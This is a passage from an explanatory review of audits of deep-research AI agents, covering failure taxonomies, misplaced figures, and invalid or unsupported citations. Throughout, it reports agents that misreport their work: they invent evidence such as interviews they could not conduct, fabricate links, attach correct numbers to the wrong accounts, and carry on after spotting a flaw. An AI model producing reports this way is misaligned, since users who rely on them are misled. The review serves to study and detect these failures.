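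Gemini's lead is uncertain. The paper reports an average score of 72.89 for Gemini, but the three scores behind the table's counts average 92.28, so at least one published number is wrong. (AFM's row has a smaller mismatch.) The judge was also a Gemini model, and the study doesn't rule out that it scored reports from Gemini models more leniently.

MiroFlow passed the most checklist items despite generation errors in 90 of 100 tasks. A report can cover every item on a four-item checklist and still contain invented evidence.

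### Do agents understand the task?

In OPPO's figures, misunderstood requirements and departures from the specification make up 21.3% of failures, compared with 17.2% for badly integrated sources, failed verification and rigid planning. These figures don't support OPPO's conclusion, as stated, that agents understand their tasks well enough and struggle instead with integrating evidence, verifying it and adapting their plans.

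The conclusion is better supported if "evidence" problems include all retrieval failures and fabrication, which together account for 52% of failures. The incomplete searches in *Characterizing Deep Research* also point to a shortage of information. Evidence problems were therefore more common than instruction problems, which still made up about a fifth of the total.

That fifth may be too low, because reports classified under other types of failure also broke explicit instructions. In one case, the user wanted a single six-column table, but the report scattered the information across several sections and was labelled as poorly organised. The figure may also be too high, because departures from the specification include faults of tone and style, which an agent can commit even when it understands the request.

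The tasks probably raised the share of fabrication. One asked for interviews with five to eight industry experts, which an agent that only searches the web cannot conduct. Inventing the material is still a failure, because the agent should have reported that it could not do the interviews. But ordinary users may make such requests less often.

A study of two other systems suggests that the balance varies widely. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined the agents' results and logs of their steps. They separated technical faults, such as malformed tool calls and blocked pages, from failures in the research itself. For long reports, they defined three types of research failure and had GPT-5 judge 100 reports from each system.

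| Reports with each failure, out of 100 | Open Deep Research with GPT-5 | Step Deep Research with Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Drift from the user's goal or constraints | 51 | 7 |
| Synthesis that the sources don't support | 25 | 80 |
| Contradictions ignored, or too much reliance on some sources | 10 | 23 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

Some reports had more than one failure. Open Deep Research's main problem was following instructions, as 51 of its 56 faulty reports had drifted from what the user asked for. Step Deep Research's main problem was unsupported content. The paper's example, which it doesn't attribute to either system, is a report on the economic effects of small airports that gave precise job and income figures from studies the agent had never managed to open. The two systems differ in both software and model, so the comparison can't show which was responsible. Another limitation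 is that GPT-5 judged reports that GPT-5 had written.

Yu and colleagues describe drift as an agent losing track of its instructions as search results accumulate. The agent could therefore understand the task at the start and still deliver the wrong report. This distinction between drift and misunderstanding would reconcile some of their results with OPPO's conclusion.

Their tests on short-answer search tasks also show that "too little information gathered" can have different causes. On one set of 100 Chinese questions, GPT-5-mini stopped searching too early 75 times, while the open model MiroThinker did so once. On a set of hard English questions, both models' most common failure was a badly written query. Telling an agent to search for longer would help if it stops too early, but perhaps not if its queries are badly written.

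Research on other kinds of agent points to a similar difficulty with instructions. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers, none of them a study of deep-research reports, and grouped more than 60 named errors into six clusters: tool use, planning under constraints, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and faults in the tests themselves. In one travel-planning test they cite, GPT-4 often met individual requirements but met all of them together only 0.6% of the time. Later reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best system with external checking software reached about 65%. A research request with a word limit, a set period, a required table and excluded sources presents the same kind of problem. The review also describes models that made up details missing from a request instead of asking the user.

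### Counts from 2026

Later counts use different categories and tasks, so they can't show whether OPPO's shares have changed. One of them, *Mr.LHDR* (2026), strongly supports OPPO's conclusion. It tested four deep-research systems on tasks with images as well as text, and assigned causes to 3,152 failed checklist steps. Misread instructions caused only 0.5% of these failures, and guessing or fabrication caused 13.7%. The largest cause, at 43.5%, was "knowledge override", which appears to mean that a model relied on its prior knowledge rather than the evidence. However, these steps lead towards an answer, and they probably leave less room for departing from a required format than a 6,000-word paper does.

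Fabrication was still common in 2026, but its frequency varied by agent. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) used a model to tag the failures described in experts' comments. Claude's agent received 48 tags for fabricated data, 2.8 times as many as o3's. Arithmetic errors that carried over into later calculations were o3's most prominent problem, and Gemini's agent stood out for technical breakdowns. The tags are rough. When the researchers repeated the tagging with simple text-matching rules, the overlap between the two sets averaged 0.34, where 1 means identical.

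Verification looks like a bigger problem in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which found 12,712 instances of 45 failure patterns in 800 runs. Failures were concentrated in the stage where agents check their own work. The five most common patterns included letting a critical flaw through (502 instances) and leaving contrary evidence unresolved (486). Software faults and other engineering problems made up only 7.9% of the total. The agents were doing experimental research, so the numbers don't transfer directly to web reports, but Gemini's agent also found a problem with the metro paper and carried on regardless.

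A short list of types can also group very different faults under one name. *ProbeAgent* (2026) compared its own grouping of 1,244 agent failures with a list of eight fixed categories. "Instruction violation" contained 107 distinct groups, and "verification failure" contained 102. In one failure it describes, the agent kept researching until its run ended and never created the file it was supposed to deliver. In another, the agent left extra files where they didn't belong, which would need a different fix.

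## Audits of the figures in reports

Classifying failures can show that fabrication is common, but finding out what happened to a particular number requires tracing it to its source. Auditors do this for each figure in a set of reports and record whether and how it went wrong. Two audits from October 2026 found that when an AI agent gets a figure wrong, it has usually found a real number and attached it to the wrong thing. Neither audit tested agents on the open web. An April 2026 audit did, but it covered products from 2025.

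### Five kinds of wrong figure

In the invented bus example, ridership in Kestwick rose 9% in the year after the fare cut, say from 40 million boardings to 43.6 million. A report could get this figure wrong in five ways.

| Error | What the report gives | Is the number on the cited page? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 12%, from no source | No |
| Miscopied | 19%, where the page has 9% | No |
| Miscalculated | 8%, worked out from the page's boardings | No, but the correct result might not be there either |
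| Out of date | 7%, an early estimate that the transit authority later revised to 9% | Yes |
| Attached to the wrong thing | 18%, the rise for buses and trams together in one quarter | Yes |

Searching the cited page for the number catches invented and miscopied figures, but not figures that are out of date or attached to the wrong thing. These categories also overlap, since an out-of-date figure is often a correct number for an earlier period. An auditor who has only the finished report may be unable to tell an invented number from one attached to the wrong thing, as with the 69% iPhone share for Japan.

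*DeepFact* groups errors by the research stage where they arise. Collection errors are sourcing failures, such as a made-up reference or a finding credited to the wrong study. Analysis errors come from misreading evidence or combining it wrongly, and include misstated numbers and results attributed to the wrong experimental set-up. Generalisation errors state a finding too broadly, for example by dropping a qualification.

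Two examples in *DeepFact*, both from reports by 2025 agents, show that errors in figures can arise at different stages. One report stated that the 2024 PILLAR trial had found that 75% of US participants preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills, but the trial was still running, and the press release the agent cited mentioned neither the trial nor the 75%. Other studies had found similar preferences, so the number may have come from one of them. *DeepFact* counts this as a collection error. Its example of an analysis error is a report that gave a correlation of 0.798 between students' engagement and positive emotions such as hope and enjoyment. The underlying study gave that correlation for "achievement emotions" as a whole, without separating positive from negative.

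*DeepFact*'s test set includes naturally occurring claims from 15 reports, and 27.0% of those claims were unsupported. The researchers deliberately oversampled claims that were important or looked wrong, so this is not an error rate for whole reports. Many of the claims were not about numbers.

The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest and planted errors in 120 of them. One planted error changed "about one" antibiotic-resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300, roughly tripling the figure. Specialists working alone in their own fields judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, so an audit that relies on one expert's reading can miss many errors.

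### Value, binding and support

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit that checks a number separately from what the number refers to. Its 540 questions draw on a fixed collection of 2,163 documents, nearly all company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the questions, 120 are about financial statements, 200 about deferred pay that companies owe their executives, and 220 about Form 13F, on which investment managers list the shares they hold.

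Filings suit this kind of audit because written rules define what each number means, though those rules don't always appear next to the number. On Form 13F, for example, managers reported values in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and in whole dollars from then on, so the same digits can represent amounts that differ by a factor of a thousand.

The researchers' software extracts each numerical claim from an agent's answer and applies three checks:

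- The value check compares the digits with those in the cited document. If the agent calculated the number, the software checks the inputs and repeats the arithmetic.
- The binding check compares what the claim says the number refers to with what it refers to in the filing. It covers the entity, concept, period, unit and scope.
- The support check establishes whether the cited source is authoritative and current, and whether it backs both the number and its meaning.

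One question was how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022, including those reported by affiliated managers. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, answered 256. That number appears in a filing, but it is only one firm's holding. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares across three filers, about 11,000 times as many. The claim passes the value check because the model copied the digits exactly. It fails the binding check on entity and scope, and the support check because the cited row doesn't show a group holding.

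Zhu and colleagues call this error "right number, wrong account". The other parts of a binding can fail in the same way:

| What went wrong | What the agent reported | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | ExxonMobil's debt due within a year as $4,892 million, which is only the long-term debt falling due | $4,955 million |
| Period | Microsoft's long-term debt falling due at the end of fiscal 2026 as $7,832 million, from a first-quarter filing | $9,227 million |
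| Unit | A JPMorgan deferred-pay figure as $0.54 million | $542 |

The JPMorgan claim passes the value check because the check ignores factors of a thousand. Other auditors might classify it as a copying error, so the count depends partly on how the researchers defined that category.

The right-number-wrong-account rate is the share of scored claims that pass the value check and fail the binding check. Let Vᵢ be 1 if claim i passes the value check and 0 if it fails, let Bᵢ be the same for binding, and let N be the number of scored claims. Then:

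r = (1/N) Σ Vᵢ(1 − Bᵢ)

A claim adds 1 to the sum only when Vᵢ is 1 and Bᵢ is 0. GPT-6 Astra had 71 such claims out of 1,347 (5.3%).

The two pass rates alone are not enough to calculate this rate. If 80 of 100 claims pass both checks, 10 pass only the value check and 10 pass only the binding check, each check passes 90% of the claims and the rate is 10%. If 90 claims pass both checks and 10 fail both, each check still passes 90%, but the rate is zero. The software therefore has to keep both verdicts for every claim, because a single "correct" or "incorrect" label would also hide the difference.

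### Where the agents went wrong

Zhu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in October 2026. These are their results as percentages of scored claims:

| | Passed value check: Claude | GPT | DeepSeek | Right number, wrong account: Claude | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | 98.5 | 99.6 | 91.6 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Deferred pay | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 6.2 |
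| Form 13F holdings | 97.9 | 97.7 | 92.9 | 18.2 | 17.3 | 34.3 |
| All | 99.0 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 14.9 |

Every agent passed the value check on at least 91.6% of scored claims in every filing type. GPT and Claude each failed at least one check on 7% to 8% of scored claims, and DeepSeek did on 22%. In 67.5% of DeepSeek's failing claims, 77% of GPT's and 81.8% of Claude's, the number was right but was assigned to the wrong account.

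Right-number-wrong-account errors dominate partly because of how they are defined. The software also counts cases where an agent does correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. DeepSeek, for example, had to name the three largest positions of the bank Jefferies and say how the value of each had changed. It correctly calculated a $243.54 million rise in an Alphabet holding but left out the largest position, a fund worth $796.5 million. Many people would call that a wrong answer. When the researchers excluded such cases, right-number-wrong-account errors still made up 54% to 72% of the remaining failures.

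The errors were concentrated in questions about group totals, like the one about Point72. On those questions, about 91% of claims passed the value check, but only 41.9% to 48.5% passed the binding check. On questions about a single firm's position on the same form, 87.8% to 100% passed the binding check. So the agents could read the form, but they often gave one firm's holding as the group's. For example, Claude reported the 23,240,649 Broadcom shares held by Jennison Associates as the holding of the Prudential group, which had 28,526,203. This answer is more dangerous than the answer of 256 shares because it looks plausible.

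Group totals made up 11% of the questions but 44% of the errors in which the right number was attached to the wrong account. The questions used only nine groups, so the pass rates are uncertain. GPT-6 Astra's binding pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 64%.

At GPT-6 Astra's error rate of 5.3%, about two in three reports with 20 such figures would contain at least one of these errors if the errors were independent. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luo and others that found a similar pattern in AI-written investment memos. Official disclosures refuted few of the individual claims, but a substantial share of the memos contained at least one refuted claim.

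Comparing answers with an answer key would have missed 37 of the 374 errors that the researchers could check this way, because the agent's number matched the reference number. In one case, an agent took a 50% limit from Apple's 2024 filing on executive pay when the question was about 2022. The limit was the same in both years, so the answer was still correct.

### How far to trust NumTrace

The software that scored the claims made many mistakes at first. Of 224 apparent failures by Claude in an early sample, 172 were scoring errors. Fixing these errors raised Claude's binding pass rate from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to its answers. The original scoring had counted nearly five times as many binding failures as the corrected version.

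A financial analyst then checked 360 claims against the original filings. The analyst overturned about 20% of the software's binding failures and about 5% of its passes, with the sample weighted to represent all scored claims. Across the three agents, these corrections lowered the binding pass rate from 90.6% to 88.0%. The analyst also overturned 26 of the 31 value failures, so true copying errors were even rarer than they appear in the table. Of the claims the analyst judged wrong in some way, 86% had the right number in the wrong account.

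The agents worked under different conditions from a commercial deep-research product. They had no web access, and each could write up to six queries for a fixed keyword search that returned five passages per query. In a trial with standard queries, this setup found all the necessary evidence for only 57% of the questions, and for 10% of those about a manager's three largest holdings. Some errors on Form 13F therefore came from missing evidence. An agent that can keep searching might do better, or it might find more numbers to confuse. Software also did the arithmetic, so the results provide little evidence of how often the models miscalculate.

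Each agent answered each question once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Claude and GPT declined to give about 17% to 18% of the requested items, while DeepSeek declined 3.3%. The software couldn't score 36.8% of Claude's claims, compared with 4.3% of GPT's. Because of these differences, Zhu and colleagues chose not to rank the agents.

### Misplaced numbers in AI-written papers

AI research agents, which write code, run experiments and report the results in a paper, make the same error. Their figures come mainly from files they produced themselves, not from web pages. In a test called Into the Unknown, nine of these agents each attempted 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science, and only 21 of their 135 papers passed a research integrity check. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the agents had made up their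 numbers.

A hand-labelled sample of 256 numbers from 18 of the papers contained 211 actual results, and the rest were settings or extraction errors. For 158 of the results, the agent's files contained the same value for the same quantity. For 47, the value was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six had no source in the files, but they may not have been invented, since some came from earlier literature and the agents may have calculated others without saving them. When the sample was weighted to represent all the numbers in the papers, misplaced values like the 47 made up 81% of the unsupported numbers.

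The mistakes followed a few patterns. Agents reported a standard deviation as an average error, a baseline result as the new method's result, and the result of a single run as the average of three. One paper gave an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only matching entry recorded that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

Searching the files for each number would have missed most of the unsupported ones, since 87% of them in one sample and 95% in the other matched something in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also altered the last digits of real figures to create values that were certainly wrong, and 88% of these still had a match. An agent's files can contain so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere. A single web page contains far fewer, so searching one should catch more invented figures, though not misplaced ones.

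Auditors therefore also have to check the words around a number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the sentence or table cell in the paper with the label on each matching entry in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly different values to check whether the match could be due to chance. For a reported "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749, the program accepted the entry "half_chain_entropy_bits", which had the value 0.87487. A result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the program did not accept the best match because it was a configuration setting.

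Of the 85 numbers the program accepted, 78 were correct. But it accepted only about a third of the correct numbers, and in a second sample, most of the numbers it did not confirm were also correct. An unconfirmed number is therefore worth checking, but the lack of confirmation is not evidence that it is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, accepted nearly all the correct numbers but also 19 of the 47 misplaced ones.

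Both labellers were members of the research team, and the sample is small. When one of them relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the original labels, 15 labels stayed the same. The other five all moved towards "wrong source", so the study may understate the problem.

Results from other AI-written papers are much better. For *ScientistCrew* (2026), raters checked 618 numbers in five papers and found one wrong, a p-value that the results didn't reproduce. The weighted figures for the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied imply that roughly a quarter to a third of the results lacked proper support. Easier tasks may explain the difference, since two of the five *ScientistCrew* papers reported a simple study that fitted one kind of linear model. The main fault the raters found was conclusions that went beyond the evidence. One of the two linear-model papers claimed that mislabelled data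 "hurts simple classifiers" in general, when the agent had tested only one.

If the raw data are available, an auditor can recalculate each figure. *PaperAnchor* (2026) has another AI agent do this, instructing it to identify the quantity each sentence describes before computing it from the data. This should catch a standard deviation that a paper presents as an average. Recalculating figures is harder for a deep-research report, because the data behind a figure on a web page are often not public.

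### Figures from the open web

In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) at JPMorganChase tested agents that did search the web. They had four deep-research products write investment reports on large US companies for the first half of fiscal 2025. OpenAI's product ran on o3, Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's on Grok 4 and Perplexity's on Sonar Reasoning. They generated one set of reports in the format of each of two investment firms, which they call Firm A and Firm B. Language models then extracted about 19 to 30 claims per report, most of them numerical, and checked each against its cited source.

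| Agent (2025) | Numerical claims supported, Firm A / Firm B format | All claims: cited source lacks the claim | All claims: source could not be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 84.9% / 82.5% | 11.2% / 10.8% | 2.9% / 6.1% |
| Perplexity | 73.7% / 81.4% | 18.5% / 17.2% | 5.9% / 1.7% |
| Gemini | 68.8% / 42.3% | 17.3% / 11.7% | 13.1% / 43.3% |
| Grok | 50.2% / 39.0% | 34.1% / 45.7% | 12.7% / 13.7% |

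Haque and colleagues found that the share of all claims that were unsupported ranged from 14% for OpenAI's agent in the Firm A format to 59% for Grok in the other format. Only OpenAI's agent stayed below 20% in both formats. Most of these results are worse than the range the researchers give in a discussion of examples, where they write that 10% to 20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. Numerical claims had less support than descriptive ones in seven of the eight comparisons.

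The test doesn't show whether an unsupported claim is false or which kind of error occurred. One report stated that the UK's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon's marketplace in February 2024, but the government page it cited gives the closing date as 3 November. Haque and colleagues call this a hallucination, but the agent might equally have used the date of another event. In another case, an agent gave Amazon's shares outstanding as about 10.6 billion. Other evidence supports this figure, but the cited page doesn't mention the number of shares.

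Some errors can be found without checking any source because the report contradicts itself. One report assumed that a bank's revenue would grow by 8% a year, but its table showed revenue rising from $128.7 billion in 2022 to $250 billion in 2029, a compound growth rate of just under 10% a year. Another valued a company on the assumption that its operating margin would settle at 32% to 34%, but forecast a margin of more than 35% in 2028 and 2029. The researchers found almost no such contradictions in reports by professional analysts. They suspect that the agents research the sections of a report in parallel and never reconcile the figures.

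The professional reports also contained errors. Because these often lack citations, the researchers had GPT-5.2 search the web for evidence on each claim. For Firm A, it found support for 76% of claims, could not verify 19%, and judged 5% wrong. Some of the supposed errors were only differences in rounding or conflicts between sources, but others were larger. One table gave the 2023 operating income of the pharmacy company CVS as $14,599 million, while the company itself reported $13,743 million. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for the agents, since finding support anywhere on the web is easier than finding it in one cited page. (The published percentages for Firm B add up to only 56%, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

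The agents in this audit are now more than a year old. The newer models in *NumTrace* copied figures almost perfectly, but from a closed collection of filings with strict rules about what each number means. On ordinary web pages, definitions are looser and footnotes are easier to lose. No one appears to have measured how often the deep-research products of late 2026 misplace figures from those pages.

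## Audits of links and citations

Readers who doubt a figure usually start with its link, so audits of citations check whether the cited page exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether every claim that needs a citation has one. Auditors have to confirm that a page exists before they can check whether it supports the claim.

### Faithfulness and groundedness

Two percentages that sound alike can give very different pictures of the same report. Let N be the number of claims in the report, C the number that have a citation, and S the number that their cited sources support. Then:

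citation faithfulness = S / C

claim groundedness = S / N

Suppose the report on bus fares makes 100 claims and cites sources for 80, and the sources support 60. Citation faithfulness is 60/80, or 75%, and claim groundedness is 60/100, or 60%. If the agent deletes the 20 citations that don't support their claims but keeps the claims, faithfulness rises to 100% (60/60), groundedness stays at 60%, and the report is no more reliable. A high faithfulness score may therefore mean only that an agent cites sparingly.

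Groundedness has the opposite fault of penalizing a report for uncited claims that need no source, such as the statement that Kestwick has buses. Citation recall excludes these claims. If 10 of the 20 uncited claims need no source, recall is 60/90, or 67%. But a judge, usually an LLM, has to decide which claims need one.

### Dead links and invented links

A link that doesn't open may have worked once, or the address may never have existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to distinguish the two cases. The researchers' software requested each address and, if the request returned an error or failed to connect, looked the address up in the archive. They classed these failed links as stale if the archive had a copy from any date, and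 as hallucinated if it had none.

They ran this test on answers that another team had collected for DeepResearch Bench, the set of 100 questions that OPPO's team rewrote for FINDER. The study gives a total of 53,090 links from ten systems, but its own counts for those ten add up to 23,269. The larger number may cover all 23 systems in the collection, 13 of which the researchers excluded. Two of the ten were deep-research agents, both from 2025:

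| Agent | Links per report | Hallucinated | Stale | Hallucinated links per report | All dead links per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 3.5% | 6.6% | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113.1 | 13.3% | 5.2% | 15.0 | 20.9 |

The difference per report is much larger than the difference in rates because Gemini's agent also cited nearly three times as many pages. Rao and colleagues suspect that an agent can invent an address by blending patterns from pages it has read, and that OpenAI's agent may have cited only addresses it had visited. They couldn't inspect either system to check.

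The study concludes that deep-research agents hallucinate links more often than chatbots with web search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. That comparison depends almost entirely on Gemini's agent, which supplied 73% of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than six of the eight chatbots, including all four of OpenAI's (5.4% to 8.8%). Gemini's agent did much worse than Google's two chatbots (4.6% and 4.8%). With only two agents and opposite results, the study can't show that agents in general invent more links. The data better supports a weaker conclusion, that agents give more dead links of all kinds, because both agents had a higher share of them than any chatbot.

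### Are the rates lower bounds?

Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as conservative lower bounds, but their method doesn't guarantee that the true rates are at least as high. It counts a real page as hallucinated if the page has gone offline and the Wayback Machine never saved it. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote, and it makes the rates too high.

Some of the "dead" pages may also have been working. In a separate check, the researchers used a real browser to open 600 addresses that had given unclear results. They found that 99.1% of those that had returned a "too many requests" error and 52.3% of those that had failed to connect were not dead. The main test counted both kinds of failure as dead links, apart from some on Reddit, so it could have classed a working page with no archived copy as hallucinated.

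Other errors make the rates too low. The main test didn't count an address as dead if the site refused automated visitors, as many academic publishers do. When the researchers opened a sample of these addresses in a browser, 83.8% still led to a paywall or a blocking page. Such a page shows that the site was running, but not that the article existed, so an invented address on a publisher's site could pass.

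The true rates could therefore be higher or lower than the published ones. About 72% of the Gemini agent's dead links had no archived copy, compared with about 35% of the OpenAI agent's. This difference is harder to attribute to gaps in the archive, which should affect both agents similarly unless the Gemini agent cited much more obscure pages.

The share of dead links also varies by subject. Rao and colleagues gave expert-written questions from 32 fields to three newer chatbots with web search. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.0% of links were dead in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine. GPT-5.1's overall rate was 8.5%, but the researchers counted its 15,273 Reddit links as working because Reddit blocks bulk checks. If all the Reddit links were dead, the rate would be 26.7%.

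Newer models seem to invent fewer sources. In 2023, researchers found that 55% of the references in literature reviews written by ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 were fake. When Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for *The shelf life of LLM findings*, those two models rarely fabricated references, though some others still did. The models were writing short reviews, however, and a deep-research agent that cites 100 pages has more opportunities to get a URL wrong.

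### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the statement it is cited for. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) checked for this in the products that OpenAI and Google offered in July 2025. The ByteDance team took 100 published survey papers and, for each, had a language model write a research request that the paper would answer. For each cited statement in the agents' reports, GPT-4o picked out the most relevant passage on the linked page and judged whether the two agreed.

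The cited sources supported 78.9% of the statements from OpenAI's agent and 72.9% of those from Gemini's. Each report had about 90 cited statements, so roughly 19 were unsupported in each report from OpenAI's agent and 26 in each from Gemini's. Other results for OpenAI's 2025 agent are similar. DeepResearch Bench put its citation accuracy at 78%, according to Rao and colleagues, and the JPMorganChase audit of investment reports found only slightly higher rates for its numerical claims.

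*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turned the complaints of the 21 experts in Salesforce's earlier study into automatic measurements. Its software splits an answer into statements and builds two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The citation grid shows which sources each statement cites. The support grid shows which sources back each statement, according to an LLM judge, whether or not the statement cites them.

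Comparing the citation grid with the support grid shows what kind of mistake an agent made. Suppose the bus report says that ridership in Port Ellery rose 6% but links to Kestwick's transit authority, while Port Ellery's own figures appear elsewhere in the source list. The citation grid has a tick under Kestwick and the support grid has one under Port Ellery, so the agent had the right evidence but attached the wrong link. If the statement's row in the support grid is empty, none of the report's sources back it, and linking to a different one won't fix the problem.

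*DeepTRACE* reports citation accuracy ranging from 40% to 80% across the systems it tested. For You.com's 2025 deep-research mode, 74.6% of statements had no support in any listed source, and for Perplexity's the figure was 97.5%. Perplexity's figure is hard to reconcile with the accuracy range, because at least 40% of its citations could be accurate only if very few of its statements had citations. The audit software may have failed to collect or read many of Perplexity's sources.

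The most recent large test gives lower rates of support than *ReportBench* did, even though it used newer models. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built their own research agent at the accounting firm PwC and ran it on 14 models. For each citation, they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was about the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. An LLM judge made the last two decisions. These are results for six of the models:

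| Model | Link opened | Page on the same topic | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links always opened and nearly always led to a page on the right topic, but that page supported the claim less than half the time. Clicking a link and skimming the page would therefore catch few of the bad citations. GPT-5.4 also scored below the older GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below the older Opus 4.5.

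Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but a true claim can fail this check if the agent linked it to the wrong page. Some of their methods may also have lowered the scores. When a citation came at the end of a passage, their software applied it to every uncited sentence before it. An agent that cited the page only for the final sentence would lose marks for the others. The relevance judge also received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. If the support judge received the same extract, it would have rejected any claim whose evidence came further down.

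The sample may have been smaller than the 130 questions the study describes. The study reports a success rate of 93.3% for two models, which is not possible with 130 questions but would fit 28 out of 30.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times the agent could use its tools, from 2 calls to 150. As the limit rose, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% with GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% with Claude Opus 4.6. The links still opened and led to relevant pages. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with more sources becomes more likely to mix them up.

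The effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Claude's scores of 74.4%, 61.2% and 61.7% match 29 of 39, 30 of 49 and 29 of 47, so they appear to be based on few citations. GPT-5.4's worst result is also well below its others, since it still scored 37.2% with 100 calls. In the main test, where the leading models made 73 to 211 calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than at any limit of 10 or more calls in this experiment. The choice of questions may therefore have mattered as much as the amount of searching.

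*ReportBench*, by contrast, found that an agent that searched at length cited more accurately than a model limited to five search calls. Sources supported 78.9% of the cited statements from OpenAI's agent, which ran on the model o3. The figure was 31.4% when Li and colleagues gave o3 itself a search tool and at most five calls. The agent also made more cited statements, about 88 per report against 16. Li and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a separate writing component, which might explain the difference.

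### Claims without a citation

To find missing citations, an auditor first has to decide which claims each existing citation covers. *DEER* (2025), a test with 50 report-writing tasks in 13 fields, has a procedure for this and illustrates it with a passage about solar panels. The first sentence cites a source for the claim that a type of solar cell reached more than 45% efficiency in the laboratory. The next sentence says, without a citation, that the improvement comes from layering different semiconductor materials. The passage then claims, also without a citation, that the panels can withstand Category 4 hurricanes.

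*DEER*'s software traces the sentence about layering to the source cited before it and checks whether that source supports it. It finds no source for the hurricane claim and records it as unsourced. A simpler checker that expects a link in every sentence would treat both as uncited. If the source supports the first two sentences, claim groundedness is 67% with *DEER*'s method and 33% with the simpler one.

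Li and colleagues counted uncited factual statements, excluding common knowledge and anything that existing references already supported. OpenAI's agent made about 39 such statements per report and Gemini's about 50. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that have a supporting one. Based on these counts and the rates for cited statements, it was roughly 55% for OpenAI's agent and 48% for Gemini's. MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which Hirsch and colleagues tested in 2026, had much lower recall, though the two studies measure it differently.

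Most of the uncited statements seem to have been true. Li and colleagues had two Gemini models search the web and vote three times each on whether the statements were correct. The models judged 95.8% of OpenAI's uncited statements and 92.2% of Gemini's to be correct. Both figures are higher than those for cited statements, but evidence from anywhere on the web counted, as it did for the professional reports in the JPMorganChase audit. Agents may also leave out citations mainly for general statements that are hard to get wrong. In addition, Gemini models were judging reports from Google's own agent.

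Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that systems that listed many links often left them uncited in the text. A long source list can make a report look well cited and lead readers to assume that the agent used those sources, but readers cannot tell which source goes with which sentence.

### Good scores for badly cited reports

In *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, Wu (2026) presents CLAIMPROBE, an audit that breaks a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the agent retrieved. It measures hallucinated claims, claims credited to the wrong source, citation quality, and how many of the necessary facts the report includes. In August 2026, Wu found that strong deep-research systems could leave out key evidence and misattribute claims while their rubric scores remained stable.

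Because CLAIMPROBE works from the retrieved evidence, the omissions it finds are presumably facts that the agent had already found and then dropped. A better search would not have prevented them. (Wu also built a replacement report writer, CLAIMWRITER, to reduce such errors.)

A rubric could miss a misattributed claim. For example, a criterion for the bus report might be "gives the change in ridership for Port Ellery". The report would meet it by stating that ridership rose 6%, even if the link led to Kestwick's transit authority or to a page about parking.

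*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) measured how often scoring with a rubric fails to penalize false facts. The study replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports, such as names or dates, with plausible but wrong ones. A judge then scored the original and altered versions against the same rubric. With rubrics that a language model had written from the question alone, the altered version scored at least as high as the original in 99 cases (13.2%). With rubrics built from collected evidence, this happened in 46 cases (6.1%).

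Even under the weaker rubrics, the false version usually scored lower. But the scores might differ by only one criterion, and someone with a single report has no accurate version to compare it with. The experiment also changed the claims themselves, whereas a misattributed claim can be worded correctly and have only the wrong link.

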